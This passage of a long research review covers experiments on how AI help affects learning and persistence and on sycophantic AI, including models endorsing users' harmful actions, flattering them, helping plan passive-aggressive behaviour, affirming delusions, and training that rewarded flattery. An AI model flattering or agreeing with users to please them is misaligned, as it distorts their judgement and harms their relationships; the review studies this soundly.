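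To study longer periods, researchers have to observe families as they are. Nicole Perry and colleagues (2018) followed 422 children from age two to ten. Toddlers whose mothers were overcontrolling tended to be worse at managing their emotions and impulses at five, and children with those difficulties had more emotional and school problems at ten. *Parenting in Overdrive* (McCoy, Dimler and Rodrigues, 2024), a meta-analysis of 53 studies, found that young adults with overinvolved parents tended to have more anxiety and low mood, less confidence in their abilities and poorer self-regulation.

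These findings have the same weakness as the early studies of crying. A child who struggles attracts more help, so the struggling may come before the help. Anxious parents may hover over their children and also pass on a genetic tendency to anxiety. In surveys, young adults often rate both their parents and themselves, and those who feel low may judge both more harshly. Overinvolved parents may well hold children back, but this evidence can't establish that they do.

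### When the assistant disappears

In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) ran three similar experiments with 1,222 adults in the United States, recruited through an online research platform. In the first experiment, 354 people worked through fraction problems that began with sums like 3/5 + 1/4 and progressed to problems with three steps. The researchers gave 191 of them, chosen at random, a chat window with GPT-5, which already had each problem and its solution, so a user who typed "answer?" got the answer at once.

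After 12 problems the chat window disappeared, and everyone did the same three problems alone. The AI users knew that ChatGPT would be missing for some problems, but not when. Anyone could skip a problem, but wrong answers didn't reduce their pay, so the researchers treated skipping as a sign of low persistence.

The second experiment repeated the first with improvements, and the third used reading questions. The table shows how people did on the final three problems, with Cohen's d in brackets.

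| Experiment | People analysed | Solved, AI group | Solved, control group | Skipped, AI group | Skipped, control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% (d = −0.45) | 20% | 11% (d = 0.27) |
| Fractions with a pretest | 585 | 71% | 77% (d = −0.20) | 10% | 7% (d = 0.10) |
| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% (d = −0.42) | 8% | 1% (d = 0.42) |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the harm. To keep only people who could do basic fractions, the researchers dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems. But an AI user who couldn't do fractions could pass by asking the AI for the answers. This rule and an attention check removed 43 of 163 people in the control group (26%) but only 6 of 191 AI users (3%).

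A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. If 26% of the AI users would also have failed the checks without help, about 44 of the 185 who stayed in the analysis did so only because they had help. If those 44 solved none of the final problems, the remaining 76% averaged 0.57 / 0.76 = 0.75, almost exactly the control group's 0.74. This is an extreme case, but it means the first experiment can't establish an effect by itself.

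Liu and colleagues fixed this problem in their second experiment, which had 667 participants. Everyone first did three easy problems without help, and the researchers dropped people who got none of them right, about 12% of the AI group and 13% of the control group. They also gave the control group a sidebar with worked solutions to those easy problems, then took it away before the final test, so that both groups lost something from the screen.

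Among people who had solved all three easy problems, AI users solved 78% of the final problems and the control group solved 85%. Looking only at this group shrank the gap in solving from 17 percentage points to 6, which is still larger than chance would readily produce. The difference in skipping was small enough to be chance. The largest of the three experiments therefore supports a modest loss of performance but leaves the loss of persistence uncertain.

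The reading experiment showed both effects. Its 201 participants compared pairs of short passages and answered multiple-choice questions, five with the assistant and three without. The researchers counted an answer as a skip if it came within five seconds, too soon to have read the passages. They had excluded slightly more AI users than controls, so they removed the two worst-scoring AI users to make the groups equal. Both gaps remained. Still, the groups had only about 85 people each, and skipping was rare in both.

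A skipped problem also counts as unsolved, so the two measures overlap. In each experiment, the gap in skipping was about half the gap in solving (9 points out of 17, 3 out of 6 and 7 out of 13). Even if the AI users would have solved every extra problem they skipped, giving up would explain only about half of their lower scores, because they also made more mistakes.

### People who asked for answers

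In the second experiment, the 61% of the AI group who said they had mainly asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems and skipped 13%. The 27% who said they had asked for hints or clarification solved 76% and skipped 5%, much like the control group. Asking for answers rather than hints may explain the worse results, but these figures don't establish that it does.

But people chose how to use the assistant, so differences in their results may partly reflect differences that already existed between them. The 12% who said they hadn't used it solved 89% of the final problems, compared with 77% in the control group, although both had worked without AI. Not using an available assistant is unlikely to have taught them fractions, so they were probably already good at fractions or liked doing them. Likewise, people who disliked fractions may have asked for answers, and they might have done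 badly even without the assistant.

The groups scored similarly on the three easy problems at the start, which counts a little against this explanation. But a short test of one-step fractions can't show much about who will persevere with harder problems. Liu and colleagues say that these comparisons aren't necessarily causal. To find out whether asking for answers does harm, researchers have to randomly assign what the assistant provides.

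### Tutors with and without guardrails

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial at a large high school in Turkey. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classes took part in four 90-minute maths sessions in autumn 2023. One group practised with textbooks and notes. Another used GPT Base, which worked like ordinary ChatGPT. A third used GPT Tutor, which gave hints that teachers had designed and withheld direct answers.

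Students with GPT Base did 48% better than the control group while practising and 17% worse on an exam without AI. The 17% is a share of the control group's score. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) converts it to 0.19 standard deviations, or about five points on an exam marked out of 100. Students with GPT Tutor scored almost the same as the control group on the exam (−0.01 standard deviations).

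Bastani and colleagues conclude that students used the unrestricted version as a "crutch". Because classes were randomly assigned to versions, this is much better evidence than the comparison of usage groups in the fraction experiment. It supports the scaffolding view's claim that the kind of help matters. But the guardrails only prevented a loss. As *On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education* (2026) points out, the result doesn't show that students learned more with the guarded tutor than with their books.

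### Programmers who let AI write the code

At work, unlike at school, people usually want the result, and learning is a by-product. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library for writing programs that do several things at once. Most had at least seven years' experience, but none had used Trio. They had up to 35 minutes and were told to work as fast as they could. Half had an AI assistant that could see their code and write a complete solution.

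Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The programmers who had used the assistant averaged 50% and the others 67% (d = 0.74). Anthropic, where Tamkin works, reports that the gap was largest on questions about finding and fixing errors. The group without AI had run into more errors and had to resolve them, and Shen and Tamkin think they learned by doing so. AI users didn't finish significantly faster on average, partly because some spent a long time writing questions to the assistant.

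Shen and Tamkin watched every screen recording and sorted the AI users into six patterns. People who handed over the whole task finished fastest, in about 19.5 minutes, and averaged 39% on the quiz. People who had the assistant write the code and then questioned it until they understood took about 24 minutes and averaged 86%. These averages are uncertain because only 26 people were spread over the six patterns, and they chose their own. Still, the results suggest that an assistant can take over a task without preventing learning if the person goes back over the work afterwards, much as a student can learn from a worked example.

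People may also be able to build on something without understanding it well. In Balepur, Baumler and colleagues' *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026), 54 computer science students built a web game based on noughts and crosses. Half used an agent that edited their code directly, and the others used a chatbot that offered only short generic snippets, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. Students who used the agent produced better games but did much worse on questions about their own code (d above 0.8).

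The agent users then had to add features without the agent, and they did no worse than the chatbot group. Balepur and colleagues' explanation is that the agent users started from better code but understood it less. Among students whose first versions were equally good, the agent users did worse at adding features. That comparison is no longer random, because a student who builds a good game without an agent is probably a better programmer than one who builds it with an agent. The randomised result matters more for someone who mainly needs a working game, but the poor understanding may matter more for someone who has to find out why it crashes.

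### When AI help improved later work

Other trials have found that students given AI do better than those without it, even after it is taken away. Contractor and Reyes gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. Half could use ordinary ChatGPT or any other AI. On a test taken immediately afterwards without AI, this half scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the others (0.28 standard deviations). Some of that gain may come from cheating, because more students in the AI group broke the test's rules. Excluding students who admitted doing so, the gain was 0.15 standard deviations.

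A week later, when nobody broke the rules, the AI group still scored 3.9 points higher (0.21 standard deviations). Their new essays, written without AI, were also somewhat better. Both differences narrowly missed statistical significance, so the lasting gain is less certain than the immediate one. But the AI group showed no sign of the loss that the Turkish students and the programmers suffered.

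How these students used ChatGPT helps explain why. Among those who used it, 61% worked with it, mostly by asking for explanations, while only 9% had it do the work and 27% did both. Students who had ChatGPT do the work submitted essays 1.5 standard deviations better than the control group's, but the advantage was gone a week later. Here too, students chose their own approach. The experiment also kept everyone in a room for a fixed time, so a student who saved ten minutes on writing had little else to do but read.

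Contractor and Reyes combined 14 other randomised trials that compared AI with no AI and then tested people without it. The average effect was a gain of 0.19 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.08 to 0.29. This average includes the loss with GPT Base and large gains among medical and dental students. It mixes very different tools and tasks, so it can't predict what one assistant will do for one person, but it does rule out the claim that learning with AI generally leaves people less able.

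Some of the best results come from tutors that developers built for teaching. In a 2025 trial by Gregory Kestin and colleagues, undergraduates studied physics both with a purpose-built AI tutor and in classes where they worked through problems. They learned more in the short term from the tutor, according to *On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education*. In *StudentBench* (2026), students preparing for the GRE, a US graduate school entrance exam, gained as much from AI tutors as from human ones, though the researchers excluded sessions in which students made little effort. The models planned the lessons and set the problems with little guidance.

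*Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) reports that an AI tutor helped English pupils write better long answers in science than their usual revision did. Medly, which makes the tutor, paid for the evaluation. Many pupils dropped out, and the follow-up was short.

Six experiments in Contractor and Reyes' review gave learners the same AI tool but steered how they used it, for example by withholding answers or making them take notes. In four, learners steered towards doing more of the thinking later scored higher on tests. In the other two, students using a scaffolded programming tutor learned no more than those using ordinary ChatGPT, and written advice led language students to paste in fewer questions but didn't improve their exam results. So distinguishing help from taking over is useful, but students don't reliably learn more from a tool that withholds answers.

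The clearest case of AI helping people without taking over involves a skill that is more emotional than technical. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a trial in which 968 people practised responding to others with empathy while an AI system evaluated and guided them. They improved by 0.98 standard deviations on most of the measures. The man with the insistent friend could practise the part he finds hard in a similar way, by writing the refusal himself and asking an assistant how it might sound to the friend.

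### Effects over weeks and months

A few trials have run for longer than a single session. In Sierra Leone, Google's LearnLM team randomly assigned 48 maths classes either to use its Gemini model in half their lessons for eight weeks or to continue as usual. According to Contractor and Reyes, pupils in the AI classes scored 0.26 standard deviations higher on a test taken without AI. Nigerian pupils who practised English with a chatbot did better on both the researchers' test and their regular school exam.

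Two Chinese experiments that added AI feedback to physics homework for five weeks found no clear effect on the final exam. Young beginners who learned programming over ten sessions did far better while they had an AI code generator, but no better in a test straight afterwards. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a meta-analysis, found no significant difference between shorter and longer interventions.

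Most of these trials took place in lessons, where a teacher kept students working, and homework may be different. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) examined millions of interactions on a commercial maths platform over nearly three years after ChatGPT appeared. It compared problems that AI could easily solve with problems it couldn't, and supervised work with unsupervised work. It concludes that AI reduced both the time students spent on problems and how much they learned from them. Nobody assigned students to use AI, so other changes in those years could have contributed, but the study covers ordinary studying, which most experiments don't.

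A study of Chinese secondary pupils by Strömberg and colleagues, which Contractor and Reyes summarise, points the same way. Pupils who used AI and rushed through their homework had the largest losses in exam scores. When pupils used AI but spent as long on their homework as others, they did no worse in exams. Again, this may be because conscientious pupils both take their time and do well in exams. But if the pattern is causal, the harm comes from using AI to skip study, which the students in the 35-minute experiment had little chance to do.

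The evidence on skills that people already have is weaker. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors who used AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. After AI became routine, the doctors found a growth in 22.4% of the procedures they did without it, down from 28.4% before. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) lists several objections. The patients before and after differed in ways that affect detection, the study included only 19 doctors, and the doctors didn't find significantly fewer advanced growths. The study is a reason to check doctors' unaided skills regularly, but it doesn't establish that AI eroded them.

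Using AI can also make people better at working without it. Contractor and Reyes cite a trial in which senior patent lawyers who had used a drafting assistant then drafted better without AI, while junior lawyers did not. Perhaps senior lawyers can see why the assistant's version is better. If so, the people with the most to learn may benefit least from having the work done for them, which is a concern for firms that expect junior lawyers to develop into senior ones.

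### Lost practice, changed expectations or frustration

Lost practice is the simplest explanation for these results. People in Liu and colleagues' control groups worked through about a dozen fraction problems and saw the correct answer whenever they went wrong, while many AI users only copied answers. The first problem on the final test was identical to one of the practice problems, so the control group had already worked it out themselves. Lost practice also explains why the programmers knew less about Trio and why the Turkish students did worse with GPT Base than with GPT Tutor, which left more of the work to them.

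Learning less may also explain some of the skipping. The researchers argue that skipping measures motivation separately from ability, because wrong answers carried no penalty. But someone who has no idea how to start a problem has little reason to guess. If AI users had learned less, they would have found more problems like that, and could have skipped them without being less willing to try.

Liu and colleagues suggest that when an assistant answers in seconds, people may come to expect problems to take seconds, so that two minutes of working alone seems unreasonable. They also suggest that people who never struggle alone don't find out what they can do, so they underestimate themselves and give up. The results of Leonard's box experiment fit both explanations better than they fit lost practice. No comparable experiment with adults and AI has yet established that people give up sooner on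 an unrelated task.

An experiment with logic puzzles provides some evidence against changed expectations. In Wu, Belem and colleagues' *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), 124 adults used clues to put six objects in order. For 20 minutes in the middle of the experiment, some of them could spend points to have a simulated assistant, which was always right, tell them where one object belonged. Some needed few points for this help and others needed many. Those who needed few asked for help about twice as often, though the difference wasn't conclusive.

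Once the help was gone, all the groups placed about the same number of objects correctly. People who had been offered cheap help took longer over each puzzle, about 112 seconds compared with 92 for people who had never had any. They may have practised less and become less fluent, but they didn't give up early. If cheap help had made effort feel unreasonable, they should have hurried or made more mistakes. Participants earned money for each correct answer, unlike those in the fractions study, so help may weaken persistence mainly when little depends on the result. The help was also slight, and about 40% of those who could buy it never did. People who bought help did worse afterwards than people who hadn't, but, as in the fractions study, they had chosen to use it, so the help itself may not be the reason.

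The remaining possibility is that people were annoyed. Someone who has just lost an AI that solved fraction problems may resent doing three more by hand, particularly for fixed pay, but no longer mind the next day. The sidebar in the second fraction experiment was meant to make the groups more alike in this respect, but losing the solutions to three easy problems is less frustrating than losing GPT-5. Annoyance can't explain everything, since the students with GPT Tutor also lost an assistant and did no worse on the exam, and the undergraduates who had used ChatGPT did better after losing it. But it could plausibly explain some of the skipping, because Liu and colleagues tested people within minutes of removing the AI.

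Researchers could separate the explanations by bringing people back the next day and giving them more fraction problems and an unrelated task, such as a hard word puzzle. If AI users had only missed practice, they would do worse only on the fractions. If their expectations had changed permanently, they would also give up sooner on the word puzzle. If they had only been annoyed, they would do about as well as the others on both tasks, except for any effect of missed practice.

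If the man with the insistent friend only loses practice by letting an assistant write his refusals, he becomes worse at writing them, and he can decide whether that matters to him. If relying on the assistant also makes him less willing to make an effort, it affects things he never asked the assistant to do, such as staying in a difficult conversation with his friend. The present evidence is much stronger for the loss of skill than for the loss of persistence.

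## How sycophancy relates to responsiveness

The assistants in the fraction and programming experiments deprived people of practice without flattering them. GPT-5, for example, gave correct answers to sums. Sycophancy concerns what an assistant tells people about their views and conduct, while taking over concerns who does the work, so an assistant can do one without the other. The table shows four ways an assistant might respond when the man with the insistent friend asks about the fourth loan.

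| | Does the task | Guides the user |
|---|---|---|
| **Agrees** | Tells him his friend is exploiting him and writes the refusal | Tells him his friend is exploiting him and suggests improvements to the refusal he is writing |
| **Candid** | Points out that it has heard only his side, then writes the refusal | Points out that it has heard only his side, asks what he wants to protect, and comments on his draft |

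If a developer removes sycophancy from an assistant that writes people's messages, the assistant becomes candid but still writes the messages. A man who uses it to refuse a friend may judge the friend more fairly, but he gets no more practice at refusing. If the developer only teaches the assistant to coach, the man writes the message himself, but he may have misjudged his friend.

Researchers who worry about AI taking over users' tasks may end up measuring sycophancy instead. According to Stanford University's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice*, Myra Cheng began studying sycophancy after learning that undergraduates were using AI to draft breakup texts. An assistant that drafts such a text takes over the user's task, but the experiments that followed tested whether AI agreed with users.

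The two faults overlap when carrying out a request implies approval of it. The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize* describes a user who planned passive-aggressive behaviour. Gemini called the plan hurtful, while GPT-5 offered to help with the phrasing. That offer made the plan look acceptable without praising it. Writing a spreadsheet formula for someone, by contrast, implies no approval of their conduct.

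### How often assistants take the user's side

Most earlier research measured sycophancy as agreement with claims, such as the claim that Nice is the capital of France. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) studies approval of a person's actions, perspective or self-image, which it calls social sycophancy. A model can flatter a user while contradicting them, for example by telling someone who thinks they did something wrong that they did what was right for them.

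Researchers reported in *Science* in March 2026 that AI models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The researchers gave 11 models 3,027 requests for general advice, 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum whose members had voted that the poster was in the wrong, and 6,560 descriptions of potentially harmful actions, including deception and self-harm. The models sided with the poster in 51% of the Reddit cases and endorsed 47% of the potentially harmful actions.

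The 49% figure is apparently a gap in percentage points, since Stanford University describes it as an average over the general advice and Reddit sets. On general advice, according to The Decoder, people affirmed the user 39% of the time and the models averaged 48 percentage points more, or about 87%. A 49% increase on 39% would give only 58%. On the Reddit posts, the human rate was zero and the models' rate was 51%.

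The percentages also leave out every answer that didn't explicitly take a side. In the 2025 version of the paper, a typical model took a side in only 885 of its 3,027 answers to general questions, though Cheng and colleagues report that the findings hold when they also count implicit approval. The human rate on Reddit is zero because of how they chose the posts. Models differed widely on those posts, from 18% for Gemini to 79% for Qwen, so a language model doesn't have to be this agreeable.

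Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University questioned the comparison with people in *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, a letter to *Science* that July. According to Simanaitis Says' *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy* (2026), Meng objected that highly rated online comments and expert answers may not resemble ordinary conversation, in which people also flatter each other. Meng also warned that a less sycophantic assistant might seem less empathetic and be less pleasant to use.

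In *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response*, Cheng and colleagues accept that no single group of people is the right comparison, because users treat the same assistant as an adviser, a neutral outsider and an editor. They had compared AI responses with the judgements of people who had no stake in the conflict, and got similar results with paid online workers. They leave open whether close friends would side with the user as often as AI does. The exchange shows why sycophancy is hard to define without knowing what the user wants. An assistant that corrects the man's refusal without mentioning the quarrel is doing its job if he wants an editor, but might be avoiding the subject if he wants an adviser.

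### Whether agreement makes people less willing to apologise

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dilemma from the Reddit forum and read an AI response that either approved of what they had done or didn't. In the third, 800 people talked with a sycophantic or non-sycophantic chatbot for eight rounds about a real conflict from their past.

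Participants who received approval became more convinced that they were right, by 43% to 62% in the imagined dilemmas and 25% in the live conversations. They were also less willing to apologise, put things right or change their behaviour, by 28% in one of the two experiments with imagined dilemmas and 10% in the live conversations. On seven-point scales, the differences in the live conversations were about one point for belief in being right and half a point for willingness to make repairs. In open letters to the other person, 75% of participants with the non-sycophantic AI apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those with the sycophantic one.

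In the Reddit dilemmas, a crowd had judged the person to be wrong, so less willingness to apologise looks like worse judgement. In the live experiment, the researchers deliberately asked for ambiguous conflicts, so some participants may have owed nobody an apology. For example, a man who has lent money three times may not owe an apology for refusing to lend more.

The study also had no truly neutral group. The non-sycophantic AI in the imagined dilemmas agreed with the crowd, so the difference between the groups could come from flattery, hearing an objection, or both. The sycophantic responses mentioned the other person and their point of view less often, which fits either explanation.

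Later research suggests that the objection may matter a good deal. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) compared a sycophantic assistant with a neutral one in an experiment with 1,099 people. After one conversation about a conflict, people who had used the sycophantic assistant blamed the other person no more, and considered that person's perspective no less, than people who had used the neutral one. This doesn't contradict Cheng and colleagues' result, because blame isn't the same as willingness to apologise. But if Cheng and colleagues partly measured the benefit of hearing the other side, their result supports Perry's argument that people learn from a friend's objections.

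Making the AI sound like a machine instead of a warm person didn't change its effect on people's judgement of the conflict, and neither did telling them that the advice came from an AI. The effect was stronger in people who thought the AI was objective, and participants rated the sycophantic and non-sycophantic versions equally objective. So a developer can't fix sycophancy by making an assistant colder, and a kind assistant may be able to disagree without losing much of its influence.

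### Three weeks of advice

Ibrahim and colleagues tested how sycophantic advice affects relationships in five main studies with 3,075 people. In the first, 228 people rated how important different kinds of support would be in a conversation about a personal problem, either with someone close or with an AI. They valued understanding and care much more from someone close than from an AI (d = 0.77), and the same was true of validation and recognition of their strengths (d = 0.64). They valued practical advice about equally from either.

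In the second study, 391 people discussed a problem with a sycophantic or neutral assistant. The sycophantic one scored higher for care (d = 0.54) and validation (d = 0.73), which are what people mainly look for in friends and family, but it did not score higher for practical advice.

For the third, 592 people named someone they would normally ask for advice, talked to an assistant about the problem, and then predicted how a conversation with that person would go. Those who had used the sycophantic assistant expected to need more effort to be understood (d = 0.18). They were also more likely to feel that they had already talked about the problem enough (d = 0.26). Both effects were slightly larger when the person was a friend or relative than in the sample as a whole, which included romantic partners.

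In the fourth study, which lasted three weeks, the researchers randomly assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic assistant, a neutral one, one that challenged their views, or no AI. People with an assistant had 12 conversations about matters such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The researchers chose situations in which the user might be making a mistake, so that approval could do harm.

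By the end of the study, people who used the sycophantic assistant were nearly as inclined to ask it for personal advice as to ask friends and family. They rated their satisfaction with social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group (d = 0.20), but they spent no less time with other people. They also felt almost as well understood by the assistant as by the people in their lives. The gap was 0.13 points, compared with 0.56 in the neutral group. Ibrahim and colleagues think people became less satisfied because friends and family compared less well with the assistant. Their statistical analysis fits this explanation but can't confirm it, because they didn't control how well understood anyone felt.

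Several other harms didn't appear. Compared with the neutral group, people who had used the sycophantic assistant were no less intellectually humble, felt no less understood by other people, and were no more certain of their views. They were no more likely to consider themselves better than average.

The effects that did appear are small. With a d of 0.20, the average person in the neutral group was more satisfied than about 58% of the sycophantic group. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that small effects can matter in total when hundreds of millions of people use AI. Each person still loses only about a fifth of a point, though three weeks is too short to show whether the effect grows with longer use. The effects on advice-seeking were no larger among people with weaker social ties, so the average doesn't seem to hide serious harm to the loneliest users.

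It is also unclear which group changed. Participants without AI completed surveys only at the start and end, and the paper compares social satisfaction only between the sycophantic and neutral groups. The sycophantic assistant may have made people less satisfied with their friends, or the neutral one may have made them more satisfied.

### What happened when the assistant disagreed

Results from the challenging group could be used to test the friction view directly. After each conversation, people in this group felt worse and less understood than those with the sycophantic assistant, and they found the conversation less helpful. They were also less certain of their views and less inclined to follow the advice. The groups' emotional well-being did not differ over the three weeks.

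But the paper mainly compares other groups with the sycophantic one. It doesn't report whether people whose assistant challenged them became humbler, or more content with their friends, than people who had a neutral assistant or none. The study therefore shows that users enjoy disagreement less, but not whether it benefits them.

A 2026 experiment by Hall and Hart, published in *Computers in Human Behavior*, found a possible benefit. According to *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* (Lee, 2026), a Korean article on why people choose agreeable AI, 438 people each picked a relationship problem that mattered to them and discussed it with one of three chatbots. One validated their thinking, another challenged it, and the third was a popular model with its ordinary settings.

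People liked the validating chatbot more, enjoyed the conversation more, and were more eager to use it again. People who used the challenging chatbot felt they had learned more, wrote longer replies, and explained their thinking in more depth. The ordinary chatbot had much the same effects as the validating one, so these users' usual experience was already close to flattery.

Hall and Hart interpret the longer replies as a sign that people were thinking harder. That is plausible, but an objection also gives people more to answer, and someone might write three paragraphs defending a view without reconsidering it. As Lee notes, the experiment didn't measure whether anyone made a better decision, and it covered a single conversation.

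Experiments on political topics provide better evidence that disagreement can change people's views. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* reports three experiments with 3,285 people, four political topics and four language models. According to PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average*, sycophantic chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while disagreeable ones made them less extreme and less certain. People considered the disagreeable chatbots highly biased and the sycophantic ones unbiased.

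An agreeable chatbot usually both validates the user and presents only the facts on the user's side. The third of these experiments separated the two. The one-sided facts accounted for most of the effect on attitudes, while the validation accounted for most of the enjoyment. If this also holds for personal quarrels, an assistant could be warm to the man and still tell him what his friend might say.

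### Why users' choices push training towards agreement

In Ibrahim and colleagues' fifth study, 500 people had short conversations with all three kinds of assistant, in random order and without labels. When asked which one they would most like to continue with, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one, well above the third expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say that their choice gave the most useful advice. Those who chose the challenging assistant more often said that it gave the most objective advice.

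Cheng and colleagues found the same preference. Participants rated sycophantic responses 9% to 15% higher in quality and were 13% more willing to use the sycophantic model again. Developers who train on such ratings can turn a modest preference into a very strong habit. Suppose that 60% of raters prefer an agreeable answer to a candid one. In the Bradley–Terry model, the agreeable answer then scores higher by ln(0.6 / 0.4) ≈ 0.405. In a common form of training, a penalty of strength β limits how far the assistant can move from its original behaviour. If training reaches the best balance between score and penalty, then:

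new odds of agreeing = old odds × e^(0.405/β)

If an assistant agreed half the time before training, a β of 1 leads it to agree 60% of the time, matching the share of raters who preferred agreement. With a β of 0.1, its odds of agreeing rise from 1:1 to about 58:1, so it agrees about 98% of the time and the 40% of raters who preferred candour almost never get it.

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then began withdrawing the update three days later because the model had become noticeably sycophantic. According to Lee, OpenAI explained that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had weakened an older one that kept sycophancy in check. In another case, reported by The Decoder, former Microsoft manager Mikhail Parakhin said that developers had deliberately trained a model to flatter after users reacted badly to its honest assessments of their personalities.

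Developers can reduce sycophancy. Lee describes a simulation in which Lorenzo De la Rosa and Vijay Madisetti of Georgia Tech tested eight models in 1,280 conversations with simulated users who held delusional beliefs. Instructing the models not to reinforce beliefs merely to please the user cut the number of answers affirming the delusions by 73.8%. No real patients took part, so the simulation doesn't show that the instruction would prevent harm. Users may also prefer the version without the instruction, which would give developers a commercial reason to omit it.

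Users' preferences are less clear than their choices suggest. Tech and Social Cohesion's *Designed to Agree* cites a study in which people said they wanted chatbots to challenge and correct them more. They may have been giving the respectable answer, or they may sincerely want correction in general but dislike it when they get it. Even in the fifth study, over 45% of participants chose an assistant that didn't flatter them.

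Letting everyone choose a style would serve that 45% better but leave the majority with flattery, so Ibrahim and colleagues think developers will have to change the models themselves. Greater personalisation may make this harder. An assistant has to know a lot about someone to anticipate what they want, and MIT's *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable* reports that personalisation can increase agreement. An agent that reads the man's email to anticipate his needs might therefore also become more likely to take his side.

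### When validation helps

People often have good reasons to want validation. An expert on technology and mental health told TechRadar, in *I find it sycophantic but it gives me dopamine hits*, that validation can help people accept their experiences and acknowledge pain, but becomes dangerous when it encourages harmful behaviour. Lee adds that a chatbot that argues with someone after a terrible day may be accurate but cruel, and that one that always disagrees is as useless as one that always agrees. Agreement isn't sycophantic when the user is right. If the friend has lied about why he needs the money, the assistant should say that refusing is reasonable.

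Agreement can do more harm when the user is about to act on it. Lee cites a South Korean survey of 1,019 people who had used generative AI in the previous month. About 44% had used it for mental health or counselling, and 17.8% of those said they had made a major decision, such as leaving a job or a partner, on its advice. The survey didn't record whether the AI had merely agreed with them. Most of those who used it for mental health or counselling apparently weren't making a major decision, and comfort may have been much of what they needed.

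An assistant can also validate a feeling without endorsing a conclusion. If a man is hurt by a friend's message, the assistant can tell him that anyone would find it painful, but that neither of them knows yet what the friend meant. This would avoid false agreement, but the assistant might still make his friends seem less satisfying. Ibrahim and colleagues suspect that a personalised assistant could make people feel understood with almost no effort, even if it never flattered them. If feeling understood so easily is what makes friends seem less satisfying, a completely honest assistant could have the same effect.

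## How to measure user wellbeing and agency over time

In Ibrahim and colleagues' three-week trial, people enjoyed talking to a flattering assistant but ended up slightly less satisfied with their social lives. Ratings of the conversations could not have revealed this drop, because a rating records how someone feels about an answer just after getting it. Agency shows later, in what the person decides and does, often without the assistant.

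A loss of agency can even raise ratings. Suppose the man with the insistent friend rates an assistant by how much better its refusals are than the ones he would write himself. In January, the assistant's refusals deserve 8 out of 10 and his own deserve 6, so he rates the help at 2 points. If a year without practice brings his own refusals down to 4, he would rate the same help at 4 points. That higher rating is honest, but it reflects his greater need for the assistant rather than any improvement in it.

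### Ratings in the moment

Researchers often ask people about their mood or the chatbot immediately before and after a conversation, so that memory doesn't distort the answers. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), participants rated their loneliness before and after 15-minute chats with an AI companion over a week. Ratings like these can show that a chat brings relief, but not whether someone who feels better for a while every evening is any less lonely by the end of the year.

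Repeated ratings can show how users' responses to a chatbot change within weeks. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), 2,028 British adults talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the model's internal activity to make some versions relationship-seeking, with humour, apparent feelings and interest in the user, and others relationship-avoiding, then assigned participants to versions at random. After the first conversation, participants rated the relationship-seeking versions as more engaging by 11 points on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the difference had shrunk to 4 points.

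Kirk and colleagues distinguish liking an experience from wanting more of it. Users of the relationship-seeking versions found them somewhat less appealing over time but grew sadder about the conversations ending, and their sadness rose faster than that of users of the colder versions. Most of the rise came in the last week, when people were about to lose the chatbot. This sadness isn't in itself a sign of harm, since people also miss good friends. But these users felt less understood by the chatbot as the weeks passed, and four weeks of talking to it did not measurably improve their emotional or social health.

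About 23% of participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. This is weak evidence by itself, because about a quarter would have shown this pattern if each person's wanting and liking had risen or fallen at random. The comparison between versions is more informative, with about one more person showing the pattern for every 23 who used a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one, though the difference was barely statistically significant.

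### Ratings in hindsight

Asking people later gives them time to see the results of the advice. Sharma and colleagues found that hindsight can reverse users' ratings of Claude. Users gave above-average ratings to conversations that might distort their judgement or actions, but the ratings were well below average when the conversation also contained signs that the user had acted against their own values, for example by sending a message they now regretted. Part of this reversal comes from the method, because the researchers identified these conversations largely by expressions of regret, and people who regret taking advice rarely give it a thumbs-up.

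Users who had apparently adopted a false belief kept rating their conversations above average. Users can report a mistake in hindsight only if they have discovered it, and a person whose values have gradually moved towards the assistant's will look back with approval. Interviews and surveys about chatbots may also suffer from recall bias, as *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025) warns.

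Researchers could avoid some of this by showing people a message they sent three months ago and asking whether they would send it again. But people also judge decisions by how they turned out. The man may regret a fair refusal because his friend stopped speaking to him.

### Tests without the assistant

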